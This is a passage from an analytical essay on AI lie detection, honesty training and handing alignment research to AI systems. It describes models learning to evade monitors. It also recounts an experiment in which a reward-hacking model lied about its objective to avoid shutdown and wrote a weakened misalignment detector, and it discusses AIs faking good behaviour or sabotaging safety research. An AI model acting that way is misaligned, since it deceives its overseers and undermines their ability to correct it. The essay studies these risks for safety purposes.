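Even a separate detector loses value if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes. If the detector misses 20% of deceptive models and every new version is deceptive, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the results are independent. This complicates the FAR.AI team's hope of using a detector to find deception, then changing the training and trying again. It doesn't rule the approach out, because five attempts put far less pressure on a detector than thousands of rewarded replies do. But the developer should report the number of attempts,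 because a pass on the fifth should reassure people less than a pass on the first.

A detector can also become part of training unintentionally. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on both MASK and CheatBench, told IT Brew that developers may be inadvertently teaching models to hide from monitors. If a monitor in the training environment stops a model from collecting a reward by cheating, the model can still earn the reward by evading the monitor. To keep a detector independent, a developer therefore has to keep it out of both the training environment and the reward.

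Ordinary honesty fine-tuning raises a milder version of the problem. In some of Wang's training examples, users ask whether an earlier answer was honest, as an auditor would. A model might learn to confess in conversations like these and keep lying elsewhere. In Wang's tests the training helped detection, and the best honesty-trained copies judged the original models' statements with an AUROC of 0.88, up from 0.82. But those original models had never learned to resist such questions. Auditors of a model that has had this training should keep some questions that were not used in it.

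### Before a model can feign honesty

The strongest reason not to put off honesty training is that it may stop working as models become more capable. Training rewards the behaviour that a grader can see. A model that has developed its own goals and can detect that it is in training could behave honestly while that serves those goals, and so keep them. This strategy isn't available to a model too weak to work it out.

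An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 gives this worry some support. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in an environment that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people, which nobody had trained it to do. In one case, it reasoned that revealing its real objective would get it shut down, and made up a harmless one. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

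Anthropic then tried to correct the model with standard training on human feedback. Afterwards, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the correction had succeeded.

The experiment shows that the order of training can matter, and that a model can learn to be honest in one setting without becoming honest in another. It doesn't show that late correction always fails. The model got hints that ordinary models don't get, and more training on programming tasks might have fixed the rest of the problem. The experiment also didn't test whether earlier honesty training would have lasted once the model was rewarded for cheating.

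This argument mostly supports starting honesty training early in a model's own training, rather than before dangerous models arrive. Developers usually pretrain a new model from scratch, so making this year's model honest doesn't make next year's honest. To keep a dangerous model from learning to feign honesty, its developer can begin honesty training near the start of that model's training, however its predecessors were trained. But the developer needs a method that works by then, so someone has to have tried it on earlier models.

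AI models also help train other models. A Claude model wrote all of Wang's honesty examples, and AI models graded many of the results. If models that write or grade training material are dishonest, they may pass that dishonesty to their successors, which is a reason to make even fairly weak models honest if they do this work.

Early honesty training can make lie detectors harder to test, because if it removes most of a model's lies, it also removes the natural examples needed for testing. A company can keep most of these examples by saving a copy of each model from before the honesty training.

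A more serious objection comes from the same Anthropic experiment. The researchers varied the instructions about cheating while the environment kept rewarding it. Strict warnings led to far more misalignment than instructions that allowed cheating. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating learns only to cheat if cheating is allowed, but learns to break rules in general if it is forbidden.

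A developer can make matters worse by demanding honesty from a model while still rewarding it for cheating. Fixing the rewards would be better, though The Decoder notes that blocking every way to cheat is technically difficult. Where a developer can't do that, Anthropic's result suggests telling the model that the shortcut is allowed during training. Neither step requires a lie detector, so a developer can take both now and save lie detection as a check it may need later.

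## Can the work be left to AI researchers?

A developer that puts off lie detection may hope that AI systems will do most of the research. They already design and run experiments, and they may soon do in weeks what would take people years. If so, someone who spends this year improving a probe by hand would gain little over waiting.

Twenty people working on lie detection for two years would do 40 person-years of research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggests that AIs as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, a thousand copies would do 2,500 person-years of research in a month. The human work would then make up less than 2% of the total, and with diminishing returns, skipping it would make little difference.

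### The argument from labour

In 2022, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, made an early case for using AI labour in this way. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Leike thought people should build a "minimal viable product" instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. This would be an AI system just good enough to help find better methods for aligning its successors.

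In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an online discussion of the proposal, one participant raised the possibility that the best time for alignment work is once models can do the research. If so, people should prepare to make the most of that time and worry less about progress now. The participant gave this view about a 30% chance of being right. Another replied that learning to get good research out of early AI systems is about as important as doing the research directly, and that doing a lot of research directly may be a good way to learn how to automate it.

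OpenAI adopted a version of the plan the next year. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever aimed to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years.

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that if AI labour speeds up the development of more capable models while safety work depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time. He therefore recommends aiming first for AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building such an AI can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could also do this work safely.

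Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should wait. He warns that expecting to hand over the work could make them complacent, even though human labour matters a great deal in the period leading up to automation. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work to train an AI on and few experts to grade its output. But he concedes that people may waste time getting AIs to do safety work that would be far easier after one more improvement in the models.

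### What AI researchers can already do

Models have become good at some kinds of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared them with human experts on eight open-ended AI development tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. To separate judgement from programming skill, the study had each model only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip. At least two of the 24 experts tried each task under the same limits, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

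The main score measures how efficiently a model uses computing time. If the expert reaches a result after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The leading models' scores have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration.

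If the three-month trend continued and applied to lie detection, a search for better probes would need a quarter as much computing six months from now. That would be a good reason to postpone large, mechanical searches. But the tasks used to measure the trend all had a fast and reliable score, which lie detection mostly lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

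Without a score to work from, both models made their own test sets. Claude Opus 4.5 took most of its test examples from its training data, and results on them often predicted the real score poorly. A team makes a similar mistake if it trains a probe on one kind of lie and tests it on the same kind.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest human competitors used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, though none of the experts' did either.

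AI labour is already speeding up honesty research. Two researchers at EleutherAI used coding agents to build and evaluate around 290 detector variants in about a month for the Aletheia's Quest contest.

Deciding which research is worth doing seems harder to automate. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, experienced safety researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements and rated them again. The benchmark uses 92 pairs in which one proposal was rated clearly higher. Other researchers' ratings favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points, while guessing would score 50%. These results are from August, so newer models may do better. The paper gives detecting deception as an example of work that is hard to verify, because it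 requires attributing beliefs and intentions to a model.

### Trusting the researcher

Suppose an AI researcher reports that it has built a detector that catches 98% of lies. If the AI is dishonest, it may have tested the detector only on easy lies, or designed it to miss the kind of lie the AI tells. The developer needs a reason to trust the report, which a good lie detector was supposed to provide. So the developer seems to need the results of the research before it can safely delegate the research.

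This objection is too strong, because people can often check work by someone they don't trust. For example, anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. But other checks depend on assumptions about the source. In an example from Carlsmith, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't have invented such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

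Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a number, and anyone can see whether it improved. Ordinary science requires more judgement, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. People can check conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, only by thinking about the arguments and debating them, and they often still disagree. He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or proof. AI researchers could then do much of this work, including experiments on how to evaluate conceptual research.

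Carlsmith also addresses the worry about circularity, arguing that creating an AI that can do conceptual research may not require much conceptual research first, just as creating an AI physicist may not require much new physics. However, an AI that builds lie detectors may be one of the models they are meant to catch, while an AI physicist isn't usually the object of its own experiments. Carlsmith accepts that an AI secretly working against its developers could sabotage research or withhold its best ideas. Reviewers in physics and biology have seldom faced researchers who were trying to make the whole project fail.

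### Which honesty research people can check

A fair amount of honesty research passes Carlsmith's test. If an AI finds a mistake in the code of a published detector, people can correct the code and run it again. If it designs a new probe, they can score the probe on lies the AI has never seen.

Developers can use fairly untrustworthy AIs to attack lie detectors well before they can rely on them to approve one, because failures are easier to check than successes. If an AI claims that a detector misses a certain kind of lie, people can confirm this from a few well-documented examples, whatever the AI's motives. A claim that the detector has no serious gaps is harder to check, because people have to consider all the lies the AI didn't try.

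All these checks require correct labels. An AI can produce 100,000 supposed lies overnight, but someone still has to establish that the model believed they were false, which is the ground-truth problem again. Experiments can help with that, but they can't settle whether role-play counts as lying or how far results on today's models apply to a dangerous one. Those questions are largely conceptual on Carlsmith's scale.

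Participants in the *A minimal viable product for alignment* discussion disagreed about how much easier it is to recognise good work than to produce it. One thought that recognising a good encryption system is plainly easier than designing one. Another pointed out that people first had to learn which attacks a good system must withstand, and guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning this. Lie detection still seems to be at the stage of learning what a good method must withstand. A thousand AI researchers could propose new detectors every day, but developers would gain little without a sound way to tell which ones work.

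### Mistakes without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that an AI with no intention of deceiving anyone could still mislead the people who rely on its research. The paper imagines a chain in which each generation of AIs does research that helps people judge whether the next is safe. Each step ends with an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

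They argue that nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it real opportunities to do harm, so researchers have to measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and then judge how well these predict what the model would do if it had such an opportunity. Experts disagree about this, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. An AI that learns from experts' approval will get better at producing work they approve of, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they are least likely to notice.

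Someone then has to combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is honest, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten labelled lies in the same way, and there is a 10% chance that this method led them all to the wrong conclusion, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden shared causes of error to be more common in research done by AIs, because copies of one model share training and blind spots. These causes will also be harder to trace if AIs produce far more studies than people can read.

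AI researchers may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI might include the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually, AIs may justify their methods with arguments that no human can follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Here, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

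In one of the team's examples, a developer wants an AI that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest, but people can't reliably grade those designs. The developer could instead train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to grade. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may become very good at predicting something other than honesty.

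The argument doesn't show how often these errors would occur, or that AI researchers would make more of them than people do. People left the threshold error in a well-known probe uncorrected for 16 months, and an AI that routinely reran published code might have found it much sooner. The lack of second chances also matters less in research on weak models, where a missed lie does little damage. It matters most in the final judgement about a dangerous model, which suggests keeping people involved in that judgement longest.

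Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to measure the problem. In one, a team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In another, AIs continue real research projects that finished after the models' training data ends, so people already know how the work turned out.

### Two plans for a handover

Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, described in 2025 how AIs might replace human safety researchers altogether. Carlsmith points out that this goes further than his own goal, since an AI can match the best human researchers and still depend on people to supervise it.

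In Clymer's plan, each AI builds one that is only slightly more capable. In his illustration, an AI that can do three months of an expert's work builds one that can do six months' work, which builds one that can do a year's, and so on up to decades. Because the steps are small, he argues, a sudden change in behaviour would most likely mean that the new AI had been faking, behaving well when tested while planning to defect once it was in charge of building the next. He uses this sequence because it is simple, and doesn't expect it to be the most efficient way to make progress.

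The first AI in the chain has no trusted predecessor to examine it, so people have to establish that it isn't faking. Clymer thinks this is most of the problem that humans need to solve. He suggests training against one detection tool and using another to check whether the training removed the faking or only hid it. A critic objected that developers mostly won't know which has happened, for example when a lie detector's alarms stop during training. Clymer agreed that this work is tricky and calls for some paranoia.

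Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, describes a similar handover, in which AIs would do virtually all the work of building their successors and also make the strategic decisions. He lists several conditions for doing this safely. The AIs must not be scheming. Tests of their behaviour must not be badly misleading, for instance because the models act differently when they recognise a test or because someone has tampered with their training. The AIs must do good work on confusing, open-ended problems where nobody can check the answer.

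The AIs that take over this work don't have to be perfect. If they are honest, sensible and competent enough to improve these qualities in their successors, each generation could leave the next in a better position. Greenblatt calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. He would hand over to AIs that are only just capable enough for the job, partly because they are less likely to scheme than more capable ones. From a good starting point, he tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks above 90%, even with a lead of only about a month over other dangers.

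Greenblatt suggests testing AIs on subjects where people happen to know more than the AIs do. This would help show whether AIs also do good work when people can't check it. Researchers could remove recent string theory from an AI's training data and see whether it makes sensible progress, or ask it to reproduce unpublished safety research. These tests take a lot of human labour and judgement, which AIs can't speed up much until developers are already prepared to rely on them. Greenblatt expects the work to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier with a few years.

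### What has to come before a handover

Bowkis's team and Greenblatt both start by assuming that the first AI researchers aren't scheming, and Clymer makes establishing this the main task for humans. None of them shows that anyone has established it. Besides using lie detection, developers can study how models behave in tests and limit what the models can do. But lie detection could provide direct evidence about whether an AI's account of its own research is true.

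How much evidence a developer needs depends on what work it hands over to AI. An AI that only searches for better probes doesn't have to be trustworthy if people score the probes themselves on examples hidden from it. But before a developer lets an AI decide whether its successor is safe, something much closer to the strong hope has to be true. The table divides honesty research on this basis.

| Honesty work | How people could check an AI's result | Timing |
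|---|---|---|
| Criteria for what a model believes | Mostly by argument, with some experiments | Before a handover |
| Reliably labelled lies, kept hidden from AI researchers | By examining the evidence behind each label | Before |
| Tests of whether AI researchers report their own work truthfully | By setting tasks with known results | Before |
| Practice at finding errors in AI research | By comparing the errors found with those planted | Before |
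| Searches for better detectors | By scoring them on the hidden lies | Mostly after |
| New versions of a detector for each new model | By the same tests, with fresh lies from that model | After |
| Detectors for models far beyond human ability | Nobody knows yet | After |

AIs can help with everything in the first four rows, as long as people make the final judgement. The models that will do the research should also get honesty training before the handover, since it makes their reports more useful even if it can't guarantee that the reports are honest.

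The speed of AI labour makes this preparation more valuable. Suppose a research programme would take people two years, and six months of that work depends on human judgement. If AIs do the other 18 months of work 30 times as fast, they finish it in 18 days, and the whole programme takes about 6.6 months. Making the AIs ten times faster again would save only about 16 days, while doing the human part in advance would save six months.
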